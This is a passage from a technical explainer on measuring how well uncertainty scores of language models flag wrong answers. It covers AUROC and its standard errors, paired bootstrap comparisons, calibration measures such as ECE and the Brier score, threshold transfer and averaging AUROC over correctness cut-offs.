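| A, E | 3 and 5: 1 | 1 and 3: 1 |
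| A, F | 3 and 6: 1 | 1 and 4: 1 |
| B, C | 4 and 1: 0 | 2 and 5: 1 |
| B, D | 4 and 2: 0 | 2 and 6: 1 |
| B, E | 4 and 5: 1 | 2 and 3: 1 |
| B, F | 4 and 6: 1 | 2 and 4: 1 |
| AUROC | 4/8 = 0.5 | 8/8 = 1.0 |

The shortcut gives the same results. For V at τ = 0.3, the incorrect answers have ranks 3 and 4, so R is 7 and AUROC is (7 − 3)/8 = 0.5.

The answers and both sets of uncertainty scores are the same in the two tables. Only the labels of C and D have changed, and this is enough to make U perfect and V no better than chance, or the reverse. (Averaged over all the cut-offs that split these six answers, U and V tie.)

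### What AUROC depends on

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged (Gneiting and Walz, 2021, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*). Doubling every entropy or taking its square root has no effect, but length normalisation can change the order and therefore the AUROC. Because the sizes of the scores don't affect it, Gneiting and Walz describe AUROC as a measure of *potential* predictive ability. For the same three answers, stated confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 give the same AUROC as 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, regardless of calibration.

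A score that is independent of correctness has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a constant score gets exactly 0.5. An informative score can also get 0.5. At τ = 0.3, V does so while placing both incorrect answers together in the middle of the ranking. Its ROC curve runs along the bottom of the square to the halfway point, rises straight to the top and then runs along the top. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve is concave exactly when the chance of error never falls as uncertainty rises. V's curve is not concave, so higher uncertainty sometimes goes with fewer errors, which the AUROC alone does not show.

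AUROC values between 0.5 and 1 have no natural scale of merit. As a convention, Gneiting and Vogel propose calling 0.65 to 0.75 "moderate", 0.75 to 0.85 "substantial" and 0.85 to 0.95 "strong".

The proportion of correct answers has no direct effect either. Duplicating every correct answer leaves the make-up of each group unchanged and doubles both the number of pairs and the number that count, so AUROC stays the same. Changing τ also changes the proportion of correct answers, but it can change AUROC because it moves particular answers from one group to the other, as C and D show.

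AUROC gives equal weight to every false alarm rate, including rates that no real system would accept. A system that can tolerate a 10% false alarm rate uses only the leftmost tenth of the curve. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) presents software that can compute the area of such a strip on its own. Its example compares two predictors of poor recovery after a brain haemorrhage, a clinical grading scale and a blood protein. In the strip with few false alarms, the scale had an area of 3.1% and the protein 3.0%, out of a possible 10%. In the strip where the hit rate is above 90%, the scale had 4.3% and the protein 1.4%. However, a strip uses less of the data than the full curve, as Nicholls (2014) notes for ranking candidate drug molecules in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*. Nicholls also argues that, over many test systems, the full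 area predicts performance at the top of the list better than measures designed for that purpose.

### Sampling error

With four correct answers and two incorrect ones, a random ordering produces a perfect AUROC one time in fifteen. Chance results like this are less likely on larger benchmarks, but the number of questions is a poor guide to how much less likely.

Nicholls explains that the error has two sources, one for each class. For each correct answer, let p be the share of incorrect answers that are more uncertain than it. For each incorrect answer, let q be the share of correct answers that are less uncertain than it. Both p and q average to AUROC. A method due to DeLong and colleagues estimates the squared standard error as

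Var(p)/n_C + Var(q)/n_W.

If either group is small, its term is large, however many answers there are in the other group.

That calculation needs the individual scores. Hanley and McNeil give an approximation that needs only the AUROC, A, and the two counts, so a reader can apply it to a published result. With incorrect answers as the positive class,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_W − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_C n_W),

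where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ is the probability that two random incorrect answers are both more uncertain than one random correct answer. Q₂ is the probability that one incorrect answer is more uncertain than two correct ones. For an AUROC of 0.80 and 1,000 answers, the results are as follows.

| Correct | Incorrect | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 0.025 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
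| 200 | 800 | 0.015 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.014 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.027 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 950 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 980 | 20 | 0.060 | 0.68 to 0.92 |

The threshold τ determines how many answers count as correct, so it also affects the precision of the AUROC estimate. The same 1,000 answers can give a standard error of 0.014 at one threshold and 0.038 at another. With 950 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones account for about 98% of the variance, so adding 10,000 more correct answers would lower the standard error only from 0.0381 to 0.0377.

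The table isn't symmetrical because the approximation treats the scores in each class as exponentially distributed, with the positive class higher on average and more spread out. That seems reasonable for entropy or NLL, which tend to be near zero for correct answers and vary widely for incorrect ones. With correct answers as the positive class, the 950/50 split would have a standard error of 0.025 instead of 0.038, so DeLong's method is the better choice for an evaluator who has the scores. Nicholls compared the two methods on forty docking tests, in which software ranks molecules by how well they fit a protein. The methods agreed closely even though the curves were far from the assumed shape. The two largest disagreements were in the tests with the fewest active molecules, eight and sixteen.

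By this approximation, Kuhn and colleagues' main results have small standard errors, about 0.005 on TriviaQA and 0.008 on CoQA, given about 8,000 questions per dataset and accuracies of 50.6% and 82.3%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used 300 questions per text dataset and 150 for ScienceQA. At an AUROC of 0.80, 300 answers give a standard error of 0.026 if half are incorrect and 0.050 if only 30 are. A ROUGE-L cut-off as low as 0.1 tends to label few answers incorrect.

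Huang and colleagues write that AUROC can be more useful when correct answers are much more, or much less, frequent than incorrect ones. This is true in one respect. If 95% of answers are correct, a system that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, but a constant score still has an AUROC of 0.5. However, the imbalance also makes AUROC harder to estimate, and readers can't tell how much harder unless the paper reports the numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

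### Comparing two measures on the same answers

Most papers want to know whether one uncertainty measure is better than another. Comparing their separate error bars is too pessimistic when both measures score the same answers, because an unlucky sample of questions usually lowers both AUROCs together. The variance of the difference is

Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 Cov(A₁, A₂).

If two AUROC estimates are uncorrelated and each has a standard error of 0.014, their difference has a standard error of 0.020. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.009, so a gap of 0.02 is more than two standard errors instead of about one.

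The paired bootstrap takes this correlation into account without a formula for it. In Robin and colleagues' version, the steps are:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the answers, with replacement. Each answer keeps its label and both of its uncertainty scores.
2. Compute both AUROCs on the new sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat, by default 2,000 times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the recorded differences as the standard error, and divide the original difference by it. The result is approximately normal if the two measures are equally good.

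By default they resample correct and incorrect answers separately, so every replicate keeps the original number of each. This helps when errors are rare. With only five incorrect answers, resampling all answers together would produce about one replicate in 150 with no incorrect answers, for which AUROC is undefined. If a study judges several answers to each question, as Sharma and colleagues did, the evaluator should resample whole questions, since answers to the same question are not independent.

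*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* reports a standard deviation for each AUROC separately, based on 1,000 bootstrap samples. On NewsQA with Qwen3.5-4B, its uncertainty score reached an AUROC of 0.751 when computed from the whole answer and 0.750 when computed from the first part, each with a standard deviation of 0.009. The two versions of the score must be highly correlated, so a paired interval for the difference in AUROC would probably be much narrower than those standard deviations suggest. It would show how much AUROC could be lost by using only the first part.

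None of these intervals accounts for the choice of τ. The bootstrap treats the labels and scores as given, so it also leaves out labeling errors and the variation from sampling the model's answers again. A much larger version of the six-answer example would give two narrow intervals for U at τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7, one near 1.0 and the other near 0.5.

### When few answers are wrong

Sampling error becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because they give fewer wrong answers. Kuhn and colleagues' model got about half of the TriviaQA questions wrong, which is close to ideal for estimating AUROC. A strong current model might get only 5% or 2% of an easy question set wrong.

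*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases a medical study needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in AUROC between two tests. With continuous scores, distinguishing an AUROC of 0.80 from 0.82 requires 2,807 cases in each class if the correlation between the tests is 0.3, and 909 if it is 0.8. With scores that take only a few values, it requires 3,709 and 1,899. A difference of 0.10 requires only 36 to 107 cases per class with continuous scores. Papers on LLM uncertainty often report AUROC improvements of around 0.02.

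These figures assume classes of equal size. When correct answers are plentiful, the Hanley–McNeil formula suggests that about 670 incorrect answers would be enough, rather than 909. To produce that many errors, a model would need about 13,500 questions if it is right 95% of the time, and about 33,000 if it is right 98% of the time. Generating ten answers per question does not remove the need for so many questions, because a model largely repeats its errors on the same question.

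Using harder questions produces more incorrect answers and narrows the confidence interval, but the AUROC then describes the uncertainty measure on hard questions. Raising τ also labels more answers "incorrect" and narrows the interval. With ROUGE-L F1, however, many of those additional answers would be correct but written as full sentences, so AUROC would partly measure how well the uncertainty score detects long answers.

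## What AUROC says about calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, but people who see "90% confident" next to an answer usually take the number literally. They expect about nine in ten such answers to be right. A confidence score C, with values between 0 and 1, is calibrated if this expectation holds at every level:

P(correct | C = c) = c, for every value c that C takes.

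When a threshold τ on a graded score decides which answers are labelled correct, calibration also depends on τ. Suppose a model always states 70% confidence, and 70% of its answers pass at τ = 0.3 but only 50% pass at τ = 0.7. The model is calibrated at τ = 0.3 and overconfident at τ = 0.7.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, E|P(correct | C) − C|. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so evaluators estimate it by sorting the answers into bins:

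ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the n answers, acc_b is the share of them that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. If the answers in a bin have an average confidence of 0.8 and 65% of them are right, the gap is 0.15. The estimate depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, a choice that papers rarely justify, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

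The Brier score is the average of (C − z)², where z is the correctness label, 1 or 0. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, it can be written as

Brier = reliability − resolution + p(1 − p),

reliability = Σ_b (n_b / n)(acc_b − conf_b)²,

resolution = Σ_b (n_b / n)(acc_b − p)²,

where p is the overall accuracy. Reliability is a squared version of ECE, so lower is better. Resolution is large when some bins are much more accurate than others, which makes it a measure of discrimination. The last term depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always says 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, and one that is right half the time and always says 0.5 has a score of 0.25, though both are perfectly calibrated.

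### Two counterexamples

Papers often describe AUROC as a test of calibration, as Liang and colleagues note in their survey. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) defines calibration "in the discriminatory sense" as whether confidence puts outcomes in the right order, and distinguishes this from what ECE measures. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the Brier score. When a paper calls a model "well calibrated", readers therefore have to check whether it computed AUROC, ECE or the Brier score.

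The first counterexample is a model that is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, as it is for any constant score, so its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Suppose a model is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.51 when it is right and 0.50 when it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.495, because the answers at 0.51 are all correct (a gap of 0.49) and the answers at 0.50 are all incorrect (a gap of 0.50). Anyone who read these confidences as probabilities would think every answer was about as likely to be right as wrong.

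In the second example, the estimated ECE also depends heavily on which bin includes the edge at 0.5. If one bin runs from 0.5 to 0.6 and includes its lower edge, all the answers fall into it. Their accuracy is 0.5 and their average confidence is 0.505, so the estimated ECE is 0.005. If 0.50 belongs to the bin below instead, the estimate is 0.495.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a less extreme pair. Model A is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. A's ECE is 0 and B's is 0.16, but only B's confidence indicates which answers to trust. B also has the better Brier score, 0.074 against 0.09.

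### The AUROC of a perfectly calibrated confidence

Even perfect calibration doesn't determine AUROC. If we draw two answers at random, with calibrated confidences c > c′, the chance that the more confident answer is right and the other wrong is c(1 − c′). The chance of the reverse is c′(1 − c), which is lower by c − c′.

Averaged over all pairs, then, the share in which confidence orders a right and a wrong answer properly exceeds the share in which it orders them the wrong way round by E|C − C′|, where C′ is an independent copy of C. The share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer is 2p(1 − p). AUROC looks only at those pairs and equals one half plus half the difference between the properly and wrongly ordered shares of them, so

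AUROC = 1/2 + E|C − C′| / (4p(1 − p)).

If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 0.5 and two random confidences differ by 1/3 on average, which gives an AUROC of 0.833. If it is spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the average difference is 1/15 and AUROC is 0.567. In the next table, every row has an accuracy of 70% and an ECE of 0.

| Confidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| always 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.21 |
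| half the answers at 0.6, half at 0.8 | 0.619 | 0.20 |
| half at 0.5, half at 0.9 | 0.738 | 0.17 |
| half at 0.4, half at 1.0 | 0.857 | 0.12 |
| 70% at 1.0, 30% at 0 | 1.000 | 0 |

A better confidence score or a more varied benchmark can move a result down this table. A better score separates answers that a worse score doesn't. To see the effect of the benchmark, suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering easy questions correctly and a 50% chance on hard ones, and its confidence matches these chances exactly. On an equal mix of the two, its AUROC is 0.738. If the evaluator drops the easy questions, AUROC falls to 0.5, even though the model and its method of computing confidence haven't changed.

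In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven models on the same multiple-choice exam questions in English and in 16 African languages, using the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Grimbly then rated the difficulty of each English question by how often up to 5,226 other models got it wrong. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was only 0.54. As a control, Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until English accuracy matched African accuracy, and the gap in AUROC stayed the same. So AUROC drops on hard questions because of which questions remain, not because a smaller share of the answers are correct.

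Difficulty may not explain the whole gap between the languages. When Grimbly compared the languages within groups of questions that were equally difficult in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on how Grimbly measured and weighted difficulty. But the models were still less accurate on the African-language versions in almost every group, so Grimbly could not tell whether their confidence was worse or the questions were harder for them.

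A high AUROC may thus mostly reflect knowledge of which questions are hard. Moran and Whiting looked for knowledge more specific to each model. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared the replies with the models' actual performance. When they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed. The replies were yes-or-no judgements, so the result may not apply to graded scores such as semantic entropy.

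When AUROC is computed over the pooled parts of many long responses, a model can score well by assigning lower confidence to parts of responses to harder questions. The same can happen when several answers to each question are pooled. A model with a high pooled AUROC may still be unable to locate the errors in any one response, so *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) separates pooled AUROC from AUROC within one response.

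### Comparing AUROC across models

Two models that answer the same questions make different mistakes, so their AUROCs are computed from different correctness labels. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that such AUROCs should not be compared directly, because each model in effect has its own classification problem.

Two perfectly calibrated models can have very different AUROCs. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. A weak model answers 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones correctly, while a strong model answers 95% and 75% correctly. Each model can tell easy questions from hard ones without error, and its confidence on each question equals its accuracy on that kind of question. The formula for calibrated confidence gives an AUROC of 0.865 for the weak model and 0.696 for the strong one, because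 the strong model's chance of success varies less between easy and hard questions.

*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) defends using AUROC to compare models. Critics had shown that altering a model can raise its AUROC while lowering its accuracy. The paper replies that users of a model altered to reach an AUROC of 1 would know exactly which predictions to trust, which is a real advantage. It also reports that AUROC and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.03 across 484 image classifiers, and that the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence that AUROC doesn't systematically favour weak models. It doesn't show that a difference between two particular models is due to the quality of their confidence, since effects in opposite directions would also produce a correlation near zero.

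Studies of language models have found both higher and lower AUROC in more accurate models. In Grimbly's data, AUROC rose with accuracy across models and languages. Cacioli tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 TriviaQA questions, using length-normalised likelihood, and found the highest AUROC (0.847) for the least accurate model and the lowest (0.760) for the most accurate. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues that judging how well a model tells its right answers from its wrong ones requires taking into account how well it performs the task itself.

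AUROC comparisons are more reliable when the model and its answers stay fixed and only the uncertainty score changes. The labels and the mix of questions are then the same for every score, so any difference in AUROC has to come from the scores.

### When rescaling can produce calibration

NLL and entropy are not on a probability scale, so they must be converted to confidences before their calibration can be assessed. An uncertainty score is rank-calibrated if average correctness falls steadily as uncertainty rises. Huang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, when correctness labels are binary, exactly one strictly decreasing function converts such a score into a calibrated confidence, and this conversion preserves the ranking of answers. Conversely, any strictly decreasing function of a calibrated confidence is a rank-calibrated uncertainty score.

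The conversion replaces each uncertainty level with the share of answers at that level that are correct. If 80% of the answers with an entropy of 0.5 are correct, an entropy of 0.5 becomes a confidence of 0.8. If this share always falls as uncertainty rises, the conversion keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same.

If the share of correct answers doesn't fall steadily as measured uncertainty rises, no strictly decreasing conversion can calibrate the measure. In the six-answer example, with a cut-off of 0.3, the measure V ranked both incorrect answers in the middle. A conversion based on the share correct would have to move the last two answers to the top. That would calibrate V, but it would change the ranking and so raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 1.

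Huang and colleagues also show that ECE and rank-calibration error (RCE), which measures departures from that steady fall, can take unrelated values. They prove in Proposition 1 that for any two numbers above 0 and up to 1/2, some confidence score has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE. This is possible because RCE depends on the order of the confidence values and ECE depends on their size. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time whatever its confidence. ECE is 0.005 if its confidence varies at random between 0.69 and 0.71, and 0.6 if it varies at random between 0.09 and 0.11. In both cases, RCE is 1/2 and AUROC is 0.5.

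In practice, evaluators fit the conversion to labelled answers. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a smooth increasing curve that maps the old confidence to the new one. Grimbly applied it separately to each model and African language, fitting the curve on half the data and testing it on the other half. ECE fell from 0.43 to about 0.05.

Grimbly also computed the share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate in English. Rescaling corrected the confidence values but couldn't change the order of the answers, so the share barely moved, from 7.6% before rescaling to 7.5% on the test halves afterwards. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%.

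### Whether the metrics agree in practice

Several papers from 2026 report both discrimination and calibration. The clearest disagreement between the two is in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026). The paper compares three sources of confidence on 842 test questions answered by small Qwen2.5 models, which got 28% of them right.

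| Source of confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The ranking by ECE is the reverse of the ranking by resolution or Brier score. According to Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence has a low ECE because it stays close to the overall accuracy, much like in the example of the model whose confidence is always 0.7. A constant confidence of 0.28 would have had an ECE of almost 0 on these questions and a Brier score of 0.202.

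Other papers find more agreement between AUROC and calibration measures. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models give before and after solving a problem. In most domains, confidence given afterwards had both lower calibration error and higher AUROC, though the gains were modest for factual recall. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.500 to 0.791. *LProp* (2026) reports that its uncertainty score had the best AUROC, Brier score and accuracy among retained answers in all three of its settings. With Qwen3, its AUROC was 0.808, compared with 0.753 for semantic entropy. But it computed Brier scores after recalibrating every uncertainty score on separate data. This removes most of the miscalibration, so the Brier scores largely reflect discrimination and can be expected to agree with AUROC.

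*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* reports AUROC and ECE for three uncertainty scores on two datasets and two models. In three of the four dataset-model combinations, the same score is best on both metrics. The exception is Llama 3 on TriviaQA, where entropy over repeated samples has the best AUROC (0.731 against 0.705 for entropy over paraphrased questions) but a worse ECE (0.364 against 0.340). ECE is hard to interpret here because entropy isn't a probability, and a different conversion to a 0–1 scale would change the ECE without changing the AUROC.

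The Brier score can also make calibration hard to separate from discrimination, because it reflects both, along with accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues had 15 models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence, and concluded that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But that model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the one they call the best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6, had the same Brier score to three decimal places, 0.103. Even a clear difference in Brier score wouldn't have established which model was better calibrated.

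Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or the ranking ability that AUROC measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful for deployment than calibration. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples is coarse, but either may still rank answers well.

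AUROC seems more useful than a calibration measure for choosing between uncertainty scores, because Platt scaling can often correct poorly scaled scores but cannot correct a bad ranking. Platt scaling needs labelled answers that resemble the ones the system will handle in use. Users who read the stated confidence directly can't rescale it, so calibration matters as much as ranking for them.

### Why a high AUROC does not supply a decision threshold

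AUROC covers every decision threshold, but a deployed system has to use a single one. If every entropy doubled after deployment, a decision threshold of 0.5 would flag many more answers, but AUROC would not change.

If the confidence c is calibrated, the threshold for answering depends only on how bad a wrong answer is compared with passing the question to a person. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad, the system should answer when 9(1 − c) is less than 1, or when c is above about 0.89. AUROC doesn't take into account how bad each outcome is, so *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) states that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model "useful", though it also rejects the view that AUROC is misleading.

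Without calibrated confidence, an engineer can choose a threshold on labelled examples and hope that it works on new ones. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how well this works for 19 uncertainty scores. They used Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of correctness, and proceeded as follows:

1. Pick a target recall, meaning the share of wrong answers that the system should flag.
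2. On 500 labelled calibration questions, find a decision threshold that reaches the target.
3. Apply that threshold to 1,000 test questions and record how far the actual recall is from the target.
4. Repeat for targets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and average the absolute differences.

They call the result the Average Recall Error and average it over five runs. The test questions below come from TriviaQA. The calibration questions come from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (also factual) or GSM8K (maths problems).

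| Uncertainty score | Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Llama-3-8B | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| EigV | Llama-3-8B | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.191 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.165 |
| P(True) | Llama-3-8B | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | Llama-3-8B | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
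| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |

With Llama-3-8B and calibration questions from the same dataset, 17 of the 19 scores had an error below 0.05. Thresholds chosen on maths problems gave much larger errors. The error for EigV was 0.191, which at a target of 80% could mean catching only 61% of the wrong answers. Only four of the 19 scores had errors below 0.10 in all their tests on TriviaQA: semantic entropy, two versions of Ecc, and MARS, a likelihood score that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the answer.

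Stated confidence performed poorly with Llama-3-8B even when the calibration questions came from TriviaQA, probably because models output only a few different confidence values. If 60% of the wrong answers have the same stated confidence, any threshold flags all of them or none, so the recall levels in between are unreachable.

The results for GPT-4o-mini are less clear. Only one of the 16 scores tested on it had an error below 0.05 with TriviaQA calibration, and for semantic entropy the thresholds from the other two datasets worked better. Sampling error probably explains part of this, because recall depends only on the wrong answers, and a model that gets most TriviaQA questions right gives few wrong answers among 500 questions.

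An uncertainty score needs a high AUROC as well as a low Average Recall Error. A random number between 0 and 1, used as the score, would have an error near zero whichever questions were used for calibration, because its distribution never changes. But a threshold that caught 80% of the wrong answers would also flag about 80% of the correct ones. Bakman and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new uncertainty score also test how well its thresholds work on different data.

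## Why AUROC changes when the cut-off moves

In the six-answer example, changing the correctness cut-off alone took one uncertainty measure's AUROC from perfect to no better than chance. This can happen because AUROC averages over pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and each cut-off produces a different set of pairs.

### Which pairs each cut-off compares

We assume for now that all n answers have different correctness scores. A cut-off that accepts the c highest-scoring answers as correct gives c(n − c) pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Raising the cut-off past one more answer makes that answer incorrect. It is then paired with the better answers instead of the worse ones, and all other pairs stay the same.

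AUROC compares two answers only if the cut-off falls between them. It compares the best and worst answers at every cut-off, but neighbours in the quality ranking at only one. At a low cut-off, only the worst answers count as incorrect, so AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates them from the rest. At a high cut-off, it measures how well uncertainty separates the best answers from a mixture of decent and bad ones. How uncertainty ranks a decent answer against a bad one no longer matters, because both count as incorrect.

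Two cut-offs can have few pairs in common. Suppose 80% of the answers pass at τ = 0.3 and 20% pass at τ = 0.7. The shared pairs match an answer from the top 20% with one from the bottom 20%, and they make up only a quarter of the pairs at each cut-off. The two AUROCs could therefore in principle differ by as much as 0.75. If 60% pass at one cut-off and 50% at the other, at least 80% of the pairs at each are shared, so the AUROCs must be fairly close.

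There may be no uncertainty score that is best at every cut-off. With a yes-or-no label, the best ranking orders answers by their probability of being correct. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) notes that with several ordered grades, an optimal ranking is no longer guaranteed to exist. For example, suppose a model's answer to one question has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, and its answer to another always scores 0.6. At τ = 0.3, the second answer should rank higher because it always passes. At τ = 0.7, it never passes and the first should rank higher, so no single ordering of the two is right at both cut-offs.

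### Averaging over every cut-off

Gneiting and Walz extend ROC analysis to graded outcomes by keeping all the cut-offs. They draw one ROC curve for each cut-off that changes the labels, and call the sequence a "ROC movie". To summarise it in one number, they take a weighted average of the areas, the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA):

CPA = Σ w_c · AUROC_c,  w_c = 6c(n − c) / (n(n² − 1)),

where c runs from 1 to n − 1. The weight of a cut-off is proportional to c(n − c), the number of pairs it compares. The weights depend only on the correctness scores, so they are the same for every uncertainty measure tested on the same answers.

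The following table applies this to the six answers.

| Labelled correct | Pairs | Ordered properly by U | AUROC of U | Ordered properly by V | AUROC of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 5 | 1.00 |
| A, B | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 8 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.78 |
| A, B, C, D | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Total | 35 | 27 | | 27 | |

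Both measures have a CPA of 27/35, or 0.771, although U has a much higher AUROC at τ = 0.3 and V does at τ = 0.7. These averages are equal because U and V make the same number of equally serious mistakes in different places. U ranks C and D ahead of A and B, while V ranks E and F ahead of C and D.

Counting pairs also gives CPA a second meaning. Number the answers 1 to n from best to worst. For i < j, let s_ij be 1 if answer i has lower uncertainty than answer j, ½ if they tie, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying AUROC_c by c(n − c) gives the number of properly ordered pairs at that cut-off. Adding these numbers over all the cut-offs counts each pair once for every cut-off between its two answers, which is j − i times. Hence

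CPA = Σ_{i<j} (j − i) s_ij / Σ_{i<j} (j − i).

CPA is the probability of ordering a pair correctly when each pair is weighted in proportion to how far apart its two answers are in correctness. Weighting all pairs equally gives the C index instead. The four pairs that U orders wrongly are 1, 2, 2 and 3 places apart, so U loses 8 of the 35 points.

The same sum leads to Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. Let r_j be the uncertainty rank of answer j, with 1 the most confident. If there are no ties, rearranging the numerator gives

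Σ_{i<j} (j − i) s_ij = Σ_j j(r_j − 1) − Σ_j j(n − j).

Only the sum of the products j·r_j depends on the uncertainty score, and Spearman's correlation depends on the ranks through that same sum. Matching the two at a perfect ranking and a completely reversed one gives

CPA = (ρ + 1)/2.

Here ρ is positive when more confident answers tend to be more correct. For U and V, ρ is 19/35, or about 0.543, so (1 + ρ)/2 is about 0.771.

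Gneiting and Walz chose the weights partly so that, without ties, CPA stays the same when the two variables swap roles, which a plain average of the AUROCs does not. This symmetry seems to matter little here, since nobody wants to predict uncertainty from correctness. A better reason for the weights is that they count the noisiest cut-offs least. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) gives the large-sample variance of AUROC as 1/(12nα(1 − α)) for an uncertainty score that is unrelated to correctness and has no ties, where n is the number of answers and α is the share labelled incorrect. The weights in CPA are inversely proportional to this variance. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is 0.018 at the median cut-off, 0.042 when only 5% of the answers are on one side, and 0.092 when only 1% are.

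Walz and colleagues also prove a version of the average for a whole population rather than a sample. If the correctness score is continuous,

CPA = 6 ∫₀¹ α(1 − α) AUROC(α) dα.

According to this formula, cut-offs between the 25th and 75th percentiles of correctness carry 69% of the weight.

Averaging AUROC over cut-offs can reverse a ranking as well as produce a tie. Gneiting and Walz compared two blood markers as predictors of survival in 161 patients with a liver disease. The patients had 156 different survival times, so there were 155 possible cut-offs. The marker that looked better at a cut-off of four years had a CPA of 0.73, lower than the other marker's 0.77.

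### What the average leaves open

CPA removes the need to choose τ, but it gives the most weight to cut-offs near the middle of the correctness ranking, and the distinction an evaluator cares about may lie elsewhere. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions truthfully and the correctness function scores every true answer above every false one. If the scores have no ties, 97% of the weight in CPA falls on cut-offs that divide true answers from other true answers. With ROUGE-L, those cut-offs mostly separate terse answers from wordy ones. A single cut-off at the boundary between true and false would measure error detection much better, but the evaluator would have to know where that boundary is.

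CPA also keeps any mistakes in the correctness ranking. The correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a lower ROUGE-L score than the wrong answer about the Pacific Ocean, and averaging over cut-offs doesn't fix their order.

When correctness scores are tied, Gneiting and Walz measure the distance between two answers by the number of steps between distinct scores, regardless of how many answers share each score. Suppose 90 of 100 answers score exactly 1 and the other ten have ten different lower scores. Of the ten cut-offs, the one that separates perfect answers from imperfect ones gets only 18% of the weight in CPA. The rest goes to the nine cut-offs within the imperfect answers.

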